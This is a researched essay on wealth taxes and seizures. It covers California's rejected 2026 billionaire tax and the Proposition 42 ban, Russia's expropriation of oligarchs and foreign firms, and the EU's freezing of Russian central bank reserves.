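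After the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland and Ireland introduced temporary taxes on certain kinds of wealth, which were much smaller and shorter-lived than earlier levies. O'Donovan reports that both governments extended the taxes and then faced a backlash, and that the taxes expired soon afterwards. Voters can thus help a government keep its promise that a levy is temporary, though their resistance also makes it harder to tax wealth at all.

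### Whether the rich leave

Few countries now have the capital controls that Europe had in the 1940s, so an owner who expects a tax can try to move, and the very rich do respond when moving is easy. Until 2001 a federal tax credit meant that a very large American estate paid the same total tax in every state. Congress then phased out the credit, so these estates owed more in states that had their own estate tax. The economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson followed the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list and found that the number living in those states fell by 35 per cent relative to the number living elsewhere. They calculated that most states still gained revenue from the tax, because one billionaire's estate could bring in more than the state lost in income tax from those who had left.

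Moving abroad is a bigger step than moving from California to Nevada. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues estimated from Swedish and Danish records that raising the top rate of an annual wealth tax by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent, with very small effects on the whole economy.

People can also respond to a tax without moving, by reporting less income. In 2012 California raised its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that an additional 0.8 per cent of the taxpayers who faced the new top rate left the state the next year. Departures and lower reported incomes together cancelled about 45 per cent of the extra revenue in the first year, which suggests that a tax increase can lose much of its yield even when nearly everyone stays.

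These studies cover taxes that recur or fall due at death. Leaving doesn't let people avoid a levy whose valuation date has passed, but it does protect them from the next one. A levy's effect on migration therefore depends on whether people expect another.

### California's billionaire tax

California voted on a tax of this kind on 3 November 2026. Proposition 40 would have taken 5 per cent of the net worth of anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, sponsored it in response to federal cuts in health funding. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the official analysis for voters, the tax would have been due in 2027, but taxpayers could have spread it over five years at a higher total cost. It generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. The state would have had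 to spend 90 per cent of the money on healthcare.

The tax would have affected about 200 people, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). Its supporters expected it to raise $100 billion over five years, which is 5 per cent of $2 trillion. The Legislative Analyst's Office predicted "tens of billions", because share prices move and billionaires would look for ways to pay less.

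Much of the argument was about what would happen to the state's income tax if billionaires left. The estimates were far apart:

- The Legislative Analyst's Office thought that the state would probably lose less than $1 billion a year.
- CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026), from a taxpayers' association that opposed the measure, put the loss at $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year, including the effects on other businesses.
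- The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* cited an estimate that the state would end up $25 billion worse off in the long run.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, losing $4.49 billion every year forever is equivalent to losing about $90 billion now. On CalTax's figures, the levy would therefore have raised more than it lost if it had brought in the full $100 billion, but not if it had brought in half as much. CalTax also attributed $2.77 billion of the annual losses to nine billionaires who had already left. That is two-thirds of the income tax that the NBER paper found all resident billionaires paid. Either those nine paid an extraordinary share of the tax, or CalTax's figure includes much more than their own income tax.

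Some objections were unrelated to departures. The tax would have raised money once, while the state's healthcare costs recur every year. The California Budget & Policy Center noted that the revenue was temporary and wouldn't support other vital services. The Hoover Institution objected that the money would arrive at a different time from the federal cuts, and it also raised constitutional and administrative problems. One such problem is that nobody knows the exact value of a private company until someone buys it.

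Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, became the measure's best-known opponent. He argued that billionaires could avoid a state tax by leaving, and suggested a national tax on loans that billionaires take out against their assets. In June the union offered to reduce the rate to 2 per cent, but Newsom's office said the tax would still be fundamentally flawed, and the talks failed.

### Money and the result

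Building a Better California, the main group against California's proposed billionaire tax, raised $333.1 million, mostly from billionaires. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave $102 million, and the records list him in Reno, Nevada. The group also promoted two rival measures, including Proposition 42, which banned new state taxes on wealth. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

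The campaign was cheap for the people who would have owed the tax. If the levy had raised $100 billion, the $333 million spent would have been a third of 1 per cent of their bill. As a group, they would have gained from spending it even if it had raised the chance of defeating the tax by only half a percentage point.

Voters rejected the tax (Proposition 40) and approved the ban (Proposition 42). ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), an Associated Press report from 20 November, puts the vote against Proposition 40 at 52 per cent. Proposition 42 had just over 51 per cent in favour with about 96 per cent of ballots counted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) puts Proposition 42's lead at 2.6 points. Both margins narrowed during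 the count. Backus's *California Prop 40 results* (2026) had reported 55.6 per cent against the tax the day after the election. The state has until 11 December to certify the final figures, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

Outside observers told the Associated Press that the defeat was unsurprising, given the spending and the prominent Democrats who opposed the tax. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, offers a simpler explanation, that Californians have long used the ballot to reject or limit taxes. But on the same day they voted to extend a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000 indefinitely. Washington State voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted an 8.4 per cent rate on income above the same amount.

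Voters in 2026 were evidently willing to tax the rich, but it is less clear why California's billionaire tax lost when the others won. It taxed assets while the others taxed income, but opponents also spent far more against it than against the measures in Washington and Colorado. It lost by about four points, so it would have passed if one voter in 40 had switched sides. In a contest that close, the advertising, Newsom's opposition and doubts about the policy could each have decided the result. Campaign spending may also have mattered more for Proposition 42, which few voters would have heard of without a campaign.

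Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires provided most of the $159 million behind Proposition 42. Advertisements for the measure presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. Firefighter and police unions supported it, as did Newsom, who had said he opposed the billionaire tax because it was a bad deal for the state.

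### What Proposition 42 forbids

Proposition 42 adds an article to California's constitution that bars any new state tax "on the ownership or control" of personal property, according to GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*. Personal property here includes financial assets, business interests, digital assets and intellectual property, held directly or indirectly, which is most of what a rich AI or its backers would probably own. The ban does not affect taxes on real estate or income, or taxes the state was already collecting by the end of 2025.

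The new article also bans most retroactive taxes, including any tax based on where someone lived before the tax took effect. Proposition 40 had used this method to stop billionaires from avoiding its tax by moving. West Germany and France had also based their levies on dates before the law was passed. California's legislature can still backdate a tax by up to 365 days if the governor has declared a fiscal emergency or an emergency such as an earthquake or an enemy attack, and if the money goes only towards that emergency. The legislature still couldn't introduce a wealth tax in such an emergency, because the exception applies only to the ban on retroactive taxes.

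Lawmakers can't override the ban, but voters can repeal it by a simple majority in another ballot measure. In *Proposition 42* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office expects the ban to make raising taxes "somewhat harder". The union's Proposition 40 was itself partly a constitutional amendment, so the union could include a repeal in its next attempt, which it has said may come in 2028. The ban also doesn't bind Congress, which could tax billionaires in every state, and moving to Nevada wouldn't help them avoid a federal tax.

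## How the Russian state took wealth from its magnates and from foreign firms

In 1996 a small group of Russian bankers helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election. But by the end of 2003 his successor, Vladimir Putin, had driven two of the group's best-known members abroad, and a third was in prison. The government usually took property without announcing a nationalization. It accused owners of fraud, tax evasion or corruption, and a court order or hurried sale then transferred their property to the state or to companies close to it.

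### The auctions of the 1990s

Until 1992 almost every large enterprise in Russia belonged to the state. Over the next two years the government gave away or sold thousands of them, mostly to their managers and workers, but it held on to large stakes in oil and metals. By 1995 it was short of money, and the Communists looked likely to win the presidential election of June 1996. Vladimir Potanin, the head of Oneximbank, proposed a way to raise cash that became known as loans for shares:

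1. Banks bid for the right to lend the government money, and the winner held shares in a state company as security.
2. If the government hadn't repaid the loan by September 1996, the bank could sell the shares.
3. The government didn't repay, and the banks sold most of the shares to companies connected with themselves.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Loans for shares scheme*, the sales could take place only after the election, so the bankers needed Yeltsin to win. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a research institute, reports that the twelve auctions raised less than $900 million. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatization programme, defended the auctions by saying that without them "the Communists would have won the elections in 1996".

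Banks often helped run the auctions they won. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, helped organize the auction of the oil company Yukos, and the organizers turned away a group of rival banks that had offered more. Menatep's owners ended up with 78 per cent of Yukos for about $309 million. In 2003 the whole company's stock market value was around $30 billion.

Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but finds that most of the prices were in line with international practice. Treisman also finds that Soviet-era managers gained more from privatization than the politically connected magnates known as oligarchs. *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), a Moscow Times column defending the scheme, credits the new owners with a 50 per cent rise in Russian oil output between 1999 and 2004, though the oil price was also rising steeply.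 The column concedes that the sales never won political acceptance.

The state had designed the auctions, accepted the results and kept the money, so the buyers could reasonably claim lawful title. But a later government could find a violation in almost any of these sales, and few voters would mind if it used one against the owners.

### Gusinsky and Berezovsky

Vladimir Gusinsky owned Media-Most, whose television channel, NTV, criticized the war in Chechnya and opposed Putin's allies. Armed police raided the company four days after Putin's inauguration in May 2000. In June prosecutors arrested Gusinsky on a fraud charge and held him for three days. In July he agreed to sell Media-Most to its creditor Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. The press minister signed an annex to the contract that linked the sale to an end to the prosecution. Prosecutors dropped the charge, and Gusinsky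 left the country and repudiated the deal. Gazprom still took over NTV in April 2001, using its position as creditor and shareholder. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities had used Gusinsky's detention to pressure him to sell.

Boris Berezovsky, who had helped Putin come to power, held 49 per cent of ORT, the main television channel, and claimed a large interest in the oil company Sibneft. He fell out with Putin in 2000, left Russia that autumn under threat of prosecution, and gave up the television stake. In 2001 his former partner, Roman Abramovich, agreed to pay him $1.3 billion to end their oil dealings. Berezovsky later sued Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion, arguing that Abramovich had used the threat of state seizure to make him sell cheaply. The judge rejected the claim in 2012 and found Berezovsky an unreliable witness, so Gusinsky's case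 is much better evidence of a forced sale.

### The destruction of Yukos

Khodorkovsky had financed opposition parties, accused officials of corruption at a televised meeting with Putin, and discussed selling a large part of Yukos to an American oil company. The state dismantled Yukos in four steps.

1. In July 2003 prosecutors arrested his partner, Platon Lebedev, over the privatization of a fertilizer company in 1994. In October armed officers arrested Khodorkovsky aboard his plane, and prosecutors froze about 40 per cent of Yukos's shares.
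2. In April 2004 the tax ministry demanded about $3.5 billion for the year 2000. Yukos had sold its oil through trading companies in regions with low taxes, and the ministry treated their income as Yukos's own. Claims for later years raised the total to more than $20 billion. A court order meanwhile stopped Yukos from selling assets to pay.
3. In December 2004 the government auctioned 77 per cent of Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that pumped about 60 per cent of Yukos's oil. The only bidder, Baikalfinansgrup, had existed for about two weeks. It offered $9.35 billion for a stake worth at least $11 billion on the valuation of the government's own adviser. Within days the state oil company, Rosneft, bought Baikalfinansgrup.
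4. In August 2006 a Moscow court declared Yukos bankrupt. Rosneft bought most of what was left in 2007, and Yukos ceased to exist that November.

International tribunals disagreed about how much of this was legitimate. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia could challenge the trading companies, and found too little proof of a hidden political purpose. It still found violations because some of the penalties were retroactive and the authorities had enforced the debt with disproportionate speed. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim was to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, but they cut the damages by a quarter because Yukos's own tax arrangements had contributed to the loss.

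Sibneft's owners, like those of Yukos, had acquired their company through loans for shares and cut its taxes by using low-tax regions. Abramovich's side abandoned a merger with Yukos after Khodorkovsky's arrest. In 2005 Abramovich and his partners sold about 73 per cent of Sibneft to Gazprom for $13 billion. The state paid a full price for Sibneft but bankrupted Yukos, probably because of Khodorkovsky's politics, since the auctions and tax schemes were common to both companies.

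A state can thus take wealth by treating the way the owner got it as tax evasion or fraud. This costs less than nationalization, since a government owes no compensation for collecting a tax or punishing a fraud. Its own courts judge the evidence, and it need not pursue anyone else who did the same thing. The accusation may even be true, because where most owners have broken some rule, a government can choose its targets for other reasons and still bring a plausible case against each.

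### The $50 billion award

Arbitrators awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders just over $50 billion for unlawful expropriation. The case arose under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy (Meerdink 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end*). Khodorkovsky gets none of the award. He writes in *On the ruling in the Netherlands* (2025) that he had ceased to be a shareholder in 2004.

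Russia spent eleven years trying to overturn the award in the Netherlands, where the arbitrators had sat. A district court annulled it in 2016, and an appeal court restored it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court then overturned the appeal ruling (JURIST, *Netherlands Supreme Court overturns $50 billion ruling against Russia*, 2021) and sent the case to judges in Amsterdam to consider Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud. They rejected that claim in 2024. On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal and called its decision "a definitive end" to the dispute, according to AP (2025). With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, according to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025) by OSW, a Polish research institute.

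The shareholders have had less success in collecting the money, and reports on their cases in the autumn of 2026 mention no sum collected. In March the High Court in London confirmed that they could enforce the award in England, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In October the Court of Appeal made Russia post nearly £1 million in security while it appeals. The judges saw a "real risk" that Russia would refuse to pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. A federal court in Washington is considering whether to pause the American case until an appeal court decides a similar one, Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case* reports.

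The Russian news agency Prime (2026) reports that two of the shareholders, Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum, have also asked Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. According to Kommersant, an EU court refused to let them join the Russian central bank's separate lawsuit over the freezing of those assets.

Another former Yukos company, Yukos Capital, won an award in 2021 and is seeking €4.3 billion in Finland. It has to compete there with other creditors, including the Ukrainian gas company Naftogaz, which has had Russian property worth about €35 million seized. Kommersant (2026) cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle's assessment that Russia doesn't have enough seizable assets in Finland to pay most of the claims.

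### Prosecutors' suits since 2022

Seizures became much more common after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Putin said in September 2023 that there would be no "deprivatization", but prosecutors were already suing owners on several grounds.

One ground for seizure was flawed privatization. In February 2024 a court took the Chelyabinsk Electrometallurgical Plant, a large producer of alloys for steelmaking, from its buyers because of a mistake that prosecutors attributed to the seller. Regional officials had approved the sale in the 1990s without federal consent.

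In January 2025, prosecutors sued to seize Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, on the ground that it was under foreign control. They argued that its owners, Dmitry Kamenshchik and Valery Kogan, had citizenship or residence rights in other countries and so needed permission to control a strategic company. A court gave the airport to the state that June.

Corruption has become the most important ground for seizure. Prosecutors argue that an owner held public office while running a business and used the office to enrich it. In July 2025 a court in Chelyabinsk took Konstantin Strukov's controlling stake in the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto, within about ten days of the suit being filed. Strukov had sat in the regional parliament for more than two decades. Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the farming company Rusagro, sat in the upper house of the national parliament from 2006 to 2014. His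 family owned 49 per cent of Rusagro until May 2026, when judges in Moscow awarded those shares to the state, according to The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026). Moshkovich rejects the accusations. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026), the Interior Ministry valued the assets taken in his case at 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion), apparently the largest seizure of the recent wave.

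Russian law generally barred claims after ten years, which should have protected both men. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that this limit doesn't apply to suits over the property of corrupt officials. The law firm Nektorov, Saveliev and Partners (NSP) has counted the anti-corruption suits that followed, and The Moscow Times' Russian service reports the figures. The averages are calculated from those figures.

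| Period | Anti-corruption suits | Value of assets taken (roubles) | Average per suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 155 billion | 12 billion |
| 2025 | 45 | almost 1.2 trillion | 27 billion |
| January–August 2026 | 54 | about 745 billion | 14 billion |

The ruling doesn't account for all of the increase, because the war was also straining the state budget. If NSP valued Rusagro at the ministry's 550 billion roubles, the other 53 suits in 2026 averaged less than 4 billion roubles each. That would fit the explanation given by Roman Makarov, a partner at NSP, that the state already controls many of the largest targets and prosecutors are moving on to former officials of every level of wealth.

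On 10 June 2026 Putin signed a law that limits challenges to privatization. According to the state broadcaster's site Vesti, a public body must now sue within three years of discovering a violation and within ten years of the property leaving public ownership. These limits also apply to pending cases without a final judgment. They should protect the sales of the 1990s, including loans for shares, from such challenges. But the limits do not apply to suits based on corruption or extremism. Kommersant reports that prosecutors had begun shifting from privatization cases to corruption cases in 2025, so the law mostly restricts a type of suit they were already bringing less often. Anti-corruption suits accounted for about two-fifths of the value of all seizures in 2025 and three-quarters in the first eight months of 2026.

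NSP puts all seizures at 3.1 trillion roubles in 2025 and 980 billion (about $11.5 billion) from January to August 2026, half as much as in the same months of 2025. The total since the invasion exceeds 7 trillion roubles, or about $84 billion, according to *No one is safe* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian site NV of a *Wall Street Journal* report and other coverage. These figures are rough, and NSP acknowledges that it can't trace every case. According to the magazine Expert (2026), Prosecutor General Alexander Gutsan has claimed more than 3 trillion roubles from anti-corruption suits alone for 2025 and the first half of 2026. NSP counted less than 2 trillion from such suits over a slightly longer period.

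The state doesn't always manage seized assets well. In July 2026 the prosecutor who had led the Domodedovo suit lost his job after Gutsan criticized how such assets were managed, according to Kommersant.

### "Temporary management" of foreign firms

The government takes control of foreign companies' assets while leaving legal title with the owners. A decree of April 2023 lets the president put the Russian assets of firms from "unfriendly" countries under temporary management. In July 2023 Putin applied it to the Russian business of the French food company Danone and to Baltika, a brewer owned by the Danish company Carlsberg. A relative of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, took charge of the Danone business, and an old acquaintance of Putin took charge of Baltika.

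Danone sold its Russian business to a Russian buyer in 2024, after Putin had lifted the order. Carlsberg sold Baltika in December 2024 for about $320 million, in a deal that also settled its legal disputes in Russia. The Italian heating company Ariston, however, recovered its Russian subsidiary in March 2025.

Russia still places foreign firms under temporary management. In September 2026, Kremlin-backed managers took over the Russian businesses of the retailers Auchan and Lemana Pro and the logistics company FM Logistic, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Managers Take Control at Western Companies Seized by the Kremlin* (2026). In October, Putin handed control of five Western manufacturers to a little-known firm whose owner, a former official, had fought in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Hands Control of 5 Western Firms to Ukraine War Veteran* (2026). The Kremlin maintains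 that temporary management isn't meant to change a firm's owner, according to the news agency Inforos. Iran used the same label, and a tribunal still found takings there.

Russian owners may now face something similar. A decree of August 2026 allows the state to take temporary control of refineries, communications systems and other critical infrastructure if the owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones. NV reports that the decree could affect at least 167 facilities.

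### Why the oligarchs didn't stop it

Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Dictators and oligarchs*, model why oligarchs with so much to lose don't install a government that would protect their property. The oligarchs in the model can spend money on rent-seeking, which here means trying to grab wealth from one another, for example by bribing judges. All of them would be better off if everybody stopped. They can choose either a weak ruler, whom any single oligarch can overthrow, or a strong one, whom they can remove only by acting together.

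The oligarchs would like a ruler who is strong enough to stop their rivals' raids but too weak to raid them himself. Sonin and Guriev show that neither a weak nor a strong ruler can credibly promise both protections. Any oligarch a weak ruler tried to restrain could overthrow him, so the raids continue. A strong ruler can restrain them all, but he can also expropriate them one at a time. The others have little reason to help the victim, because they still have their own fortunes, may get the victim's assets cheaply, and could lose everything in a failed revolt. Removing a strong ruler requires consensus, so a single oligarch who refuses to join can save him.

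A small calculation, which is not from the model itself, shows what the choice depends on. Suppose raids under a weak ruler cost each oligarch a share L of his yearly income. A strong ruler ends the raids but brings a yearly seizure hazard of h for each oligarch's whole fortune. With an interest rate of r, the strong ruler is the better choice only if

h < r × L / (1 − L).

If raids under a weak ruler cost the oligarchs 40 per cent of their income and the interest rate is 10 per cent, they should accept a strong ruler only if the chance that he seizes their wealth is below about 6.7 per cent a year. In the model they often choose a weak ruler, especially when the economy is volatile. A plausible reason is that large swings in value more often make some fortune worth seizing, as jumps in the oil price did for oil companies.

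The model fits Russia in outline. The oligarchs fought each other for companies under Yeltsin, then lost them one by one under Putin. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, the main business association asked Putin for reassurance, but its members did little else in response. But the oligarchs hadn't knowingly chosen a strong ruler. Berezovsky, for example, expected Putin to be grateful. Putin's strength also came from the security services and from voters, many of whom were glad to see the oligarchs humbled.

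In 2000 the magnates owned banks, television channels and much of the oil industry, but they didn't control the prosecutors, the judges or the police. Their property titles, licences and broadcasting rights depended on officials who didn't answer to them, so their wealth could do little to protect them. It had protected them better in 1996, when the president needed their money and television channels to stay in office.

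### The magnates who stayed loyal

Many of the richest Russians have kept their fortunes. Potanin still controls Norilsk Nickel, which he acquired through the loans-for-shares scheme he had proposed. The Straits Times names three other magnates who have held political office (Abramovich, Andrey Guryev and Suleiman Kerimov) and notes that prosecutors have accused none of them. Most of those who lost their companies had weaker ties to the Kremlin. Loyalty and good connections therefore seem to reduce the risk of seizure considerably.

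Political loyalty doesn't remove the risk of losing a company. Strukov belonged to the ruling party and received a state honour from Putin in 2021. Moshkovich attended Putin's meeting with business leaders on the day of the invasion of Ukraine. According to an unnamed source in The Straits Times, acquaintances asked Putin to intervene in Moshkovich's case, and Putin declined. It's hard to test how well loyalty protects owners, because anyone who loses a company looks in hindsight as if they had already fallen out of favour.

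Loyal owners may also have to pay. NV reports that the wealthiest Russians, alarmed by the seizures, made "voluntary" contributions of hundreds of billions of roubles to the state budget in 2026. Maria Snegovaya, a political scientist at a Washington research institute, told The Straits Times that membership of the Russian elite is conditional. Magnates who must support the government to keep their fortunes can't easily use that money to oppose it.

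The safest owners may be those who receive confiscated assets. More than 90 per cent of these assets go to state corporations or to Putin's longtime friends, according to Arnold Khachaturov of the research centre Cedar, whom NV cites. The economist Andrei Yakovlev, in Charter 97's summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report (2026), attributes the recent seizures to there being less to divide, with the groups closest to the Kremlin trying to take what remains. Seizures made up 7 per cent of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2026. Loyalty has also hurt owners abroad, since Western governments later imposed sanctions on most of the businessmen who attended Putin's meeting on the day of the invasion.

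## The freezing of Russian reserves and oligarch assets after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Russian central bank owned about $630 billion of reserves, the gold and foreign assets that a country keeps to support its currency and pay for imports. Within four days Western governments had blocked about $300 billion of them. They also froze the bank accounts, houses and yachts of many of Russia's richest people. These governments have since taken much of the income from the frozen reserves but have left the reserves in Russia's name. The oligarchs have permanently lost very little.

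### How one order blocked the reserves

Unlike gold, a central bank's euro reserves can't be stored at home except as banknotes. They are claims on others, such as French government bonds, recorded in a custodian's books. Most of Russia's were recorded at Euroclear, the Brussels depository. *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw 2026) quotes Euroclear's chief executive at the time, Lieve Mostrey, who compared the firm to a notary or an accountant. It ensures that the seller of a bond gets the money and the buyer gets the bond. In March 2024 it held more than €38 trillion of securities for its clients.

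Russia could sell a bond held at Euroclear only if Euroclear recorded the transfer. Western leaders announced on Saturday 26 February 2022 that they would block Russia's reserves, and by Monday the EU had banned transactions involving those reserves. Euroclear stopped processing Russia's instructions, which left Russia unable to sell the bonds it held there.

Russia had prepared for American sanctions but not European ones. From 2018 its central bank moved much of its money out of dollars and into euros, yuan and gold. The yuan and the gold held in Russian vaults made up almost two-fifths of the reserves at the start of 2022, and both stayed out of Western reach. Balliauw finds it a mystery that Russia left so much in the West, and supposes it expected a short war and a weak response.

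The EU holds about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money, about €185 billion of it at Euroclear. ABC News' *EU proposes fresh $49 billion loan for Ukraine as war costs mount* (2026) gives a higher figure for Euroclear, €204 billion at the end of September, probably because it includes money belonging to other sanctioned Russians. Japan, Britain, France, Canada, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States hold most of the rest, in that order, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's frozen assets are Europe's hot topic once again*.

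### Taking the interest

As Russia's bonds matured, the issuers repaid them in cash. Euroclear couldn't pass the cash on, so it invested the money and earned billions. The EU maintains that these earnings don't belong to Russia, a position its diplomatic service, the EEAS, explains in *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (2026). On this view, Euroclear owes Russia the cash from the bonds but not what it earned by investing that cash. Euroclear doesn't normally pay interest on cash that clients leave with it, which supports the argument. But unlike Russia, ordinary clients can withdraw their cash and invest it elsewhere.

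The EU moved from freezing the money to spending its income in three steps:

1. In February 2024 it ordered depositories with more than €1 million of the central bank's assets to set the extra earnings aside.
2. In May 2024 it assigned the net profits to Ukraine. Euroclear could temporarily keep a tenth as a buffer against Russian lawsuits, and 0.3 per cent for its costs. Belgium had already promised Ukraine the corporate tax that it collects on the earnings.
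3. In October 2024 the G7 countries approved loans to Ukraine of €45 billion, which the future profits would repay.

The fifth transfer, of €1.4 billion, arrived in August 2026 and brought the total to €8 billion. Loan repayments take 95 per cent of this transfer and military aid 5 per cent. Income from the frozen assets is shrinking as interest rates fall. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) put Euroclear's earnings from them at €3.6 billion for the year to date in October, 6 per cent less than in the same period of 2025.

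Repaying €45 billion at €1.4 billion every six months would take about 16 years, even without interest on the loans. The G7 lenders were therefore counting on a very long freeze or on Russian reparations. The loans also gave them a reason to maintain the freeze, because the profits would stop if Russia got its money back.

In April 2024 the US Congress passed the REPO for Ukrainians Act, which authorizes the president to confiscate Russian state assets in the United States, including reserves, and transfer them to a fund for Ukraine. The act also restricts the release of these assets until Russia has ended the war and dealt with compensation. Joe Biden left office without using the power. Only about $5 billion was within reach, because Russia had already moved most of its dollars, so a confiscation would have set a precedent for little money. According to *Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by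 the Swedish research institute SIEPS, the Trump administration's 28-point peace plan of November 2025 would have put some of the frozen assets into American-led rebuilding in Ukraine, with half of the profits going to the United States.

### Making the freeze indefinite

Until December 2025, all 27 EU governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended it with a single no vote. This made it unsafe to lend against the assets. If each renewal had a 3 per cent chance of failing, the freeze would have had only about a 74 per cent chance of lasting five years.

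On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2600, nine days after it was proposed. The regulation has no expiry date. Its legal basis is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency measures "appropriate to the economic situation", with energy shortages given as an example. Measures under this article need only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the European Parliament has no vote.

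The regulation sets three conditions for releasing the assets. Russia must stop the war, it must pay Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without cost to the EU, and its actions must no longer pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. Even then, the assets stay frozen unless the Commission proposes their release and a qualified majority of governments approves it. Previously, a single government could have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it. The Commission must review the regulation every year, for the first time by 31 December 2026.

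The legal basis for the freeze is open to challenge. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly added a statement to the minutes that the vote should not become a precedent for avoiding vetoes in foreign policy. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the vote unlawful. The Russian central bank has challenged the freeze in the EU's General Court, where the case is pending. SIEPS thinks EU judges would probably keep the regulation's effects in place even if they found that the Council had used the wrong treaty article.

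### The loan that Belgium stopped

The regulation cleared the way for a much larger use of the money. Ukraine was due to run out of funds in the spring of 2026, and the United States had stopped paying. The European Commission proposed a "reparations loan", which European Pravda's *Why Belgium is blocking the transfer of frozen Russian assets to Ukraine* (2025) describes. It would have worked like this:

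1. Euroclear would lend the EU about €180 billion of the Russian cash without interest.
2. The EU would lend Ukraine €140 billion and use about €40 billion to repay the earlier G7 loans.
3. Ukraine would repay the EU only after Russia had paid reparations.
4. The EU would then repay Euroclear, which could again pay Russia.

Russia would have kept its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could argue that the loan confiscated nothing. This mattered because international law gives a central bank's property strong immunity from seizure. A state may suspend some of its obligations towards a country that has broken international law, in order to make it comply. Such countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and a loan is easier to reverse than a confiscation.

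If the freeze ended before Russia had paid, Russia could demand its €180 billion at once. Euroclear would hold only a long-term promise from the EU, and the EU would hold a promise from a country unable to pay, so someone else would have to provide the cash. According to Kommersant, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, later told the newspaper *Le Soir* that no amount of capital would let the firm withstand a forced transfer of the assets. Its shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first.

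Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, also feared an arbitration claim for expropriation under a 1989 investment treaty that Belgium and Luxembourg had signed with the Soviet Union. Russia inherited the treaty. A Russian claim for the money at Euroclear alone would equal almost a third of Belgium's yearly output. Belgium might have won, since a treaty written for investors may not cover a central bank's reserves. But Balliauw stresses that arbitration is highly unpredictable, and a small country can't easily take even a small risk of a loss of that size.

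De Wever therefore asked other governments to share the risk. According to *Time for the EU to Decide*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, his conditions included guarantees with no time limit, set higher than the loan to cover legal costs. Other EU countries holding Russian reserves would also have to take part. He compared the money to a goose that lays golden eggs, and said that if Europe was going to eat Belgium's goose, it should eat all the others as well.

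Balliauw blames the failure partly on bad diplomacy. A meeting on 7 November 2025 broke up after a Commission official accused the Belgians of protecting their tax revenue. The Commission also insisted that Hungary would veto the alternative, ordinary EU borrowing, but apparently never asked the Hungarians. When the Belgians asked, they learned that Hungary would let other countries borrow as long as it didn't have to contribute.

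Belgium also had more support than it seemed. *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank worried that foreign governments would move their reserves out of the euro, and declined to provide emergency cash for the scheme. Euronews (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the United States had lobbied several EU countries to block the loan. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, reported that Belgium and Euroclear feared Russia would confiscate European companies' assets in retaliation, and that France joined Italy in leading the opposition. Denmark's prime minister threatened to outvote Belgium, but De Wever knew from calls to his colleagues that he had a blocking minority.

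EU leaders dropped the scheme at their summit of 18–19 December and chose instead to borrow €90 billion on the capital markets to lend to Ukraine (Michigan Public, 2025). The loan is interest-free, and the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary are exempt from guaranteeing it, according to OSW's *A bitter compromise over the EU’s financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine has to repay it only if Russia pays reparations. António Costa, who chairs the summits, said that the EU "reserves its right" to repay the loan from the frozen assets (Kyiv Post, *EU Council Ends Uncertainty With €90B Loan Decision for Ukraine*).

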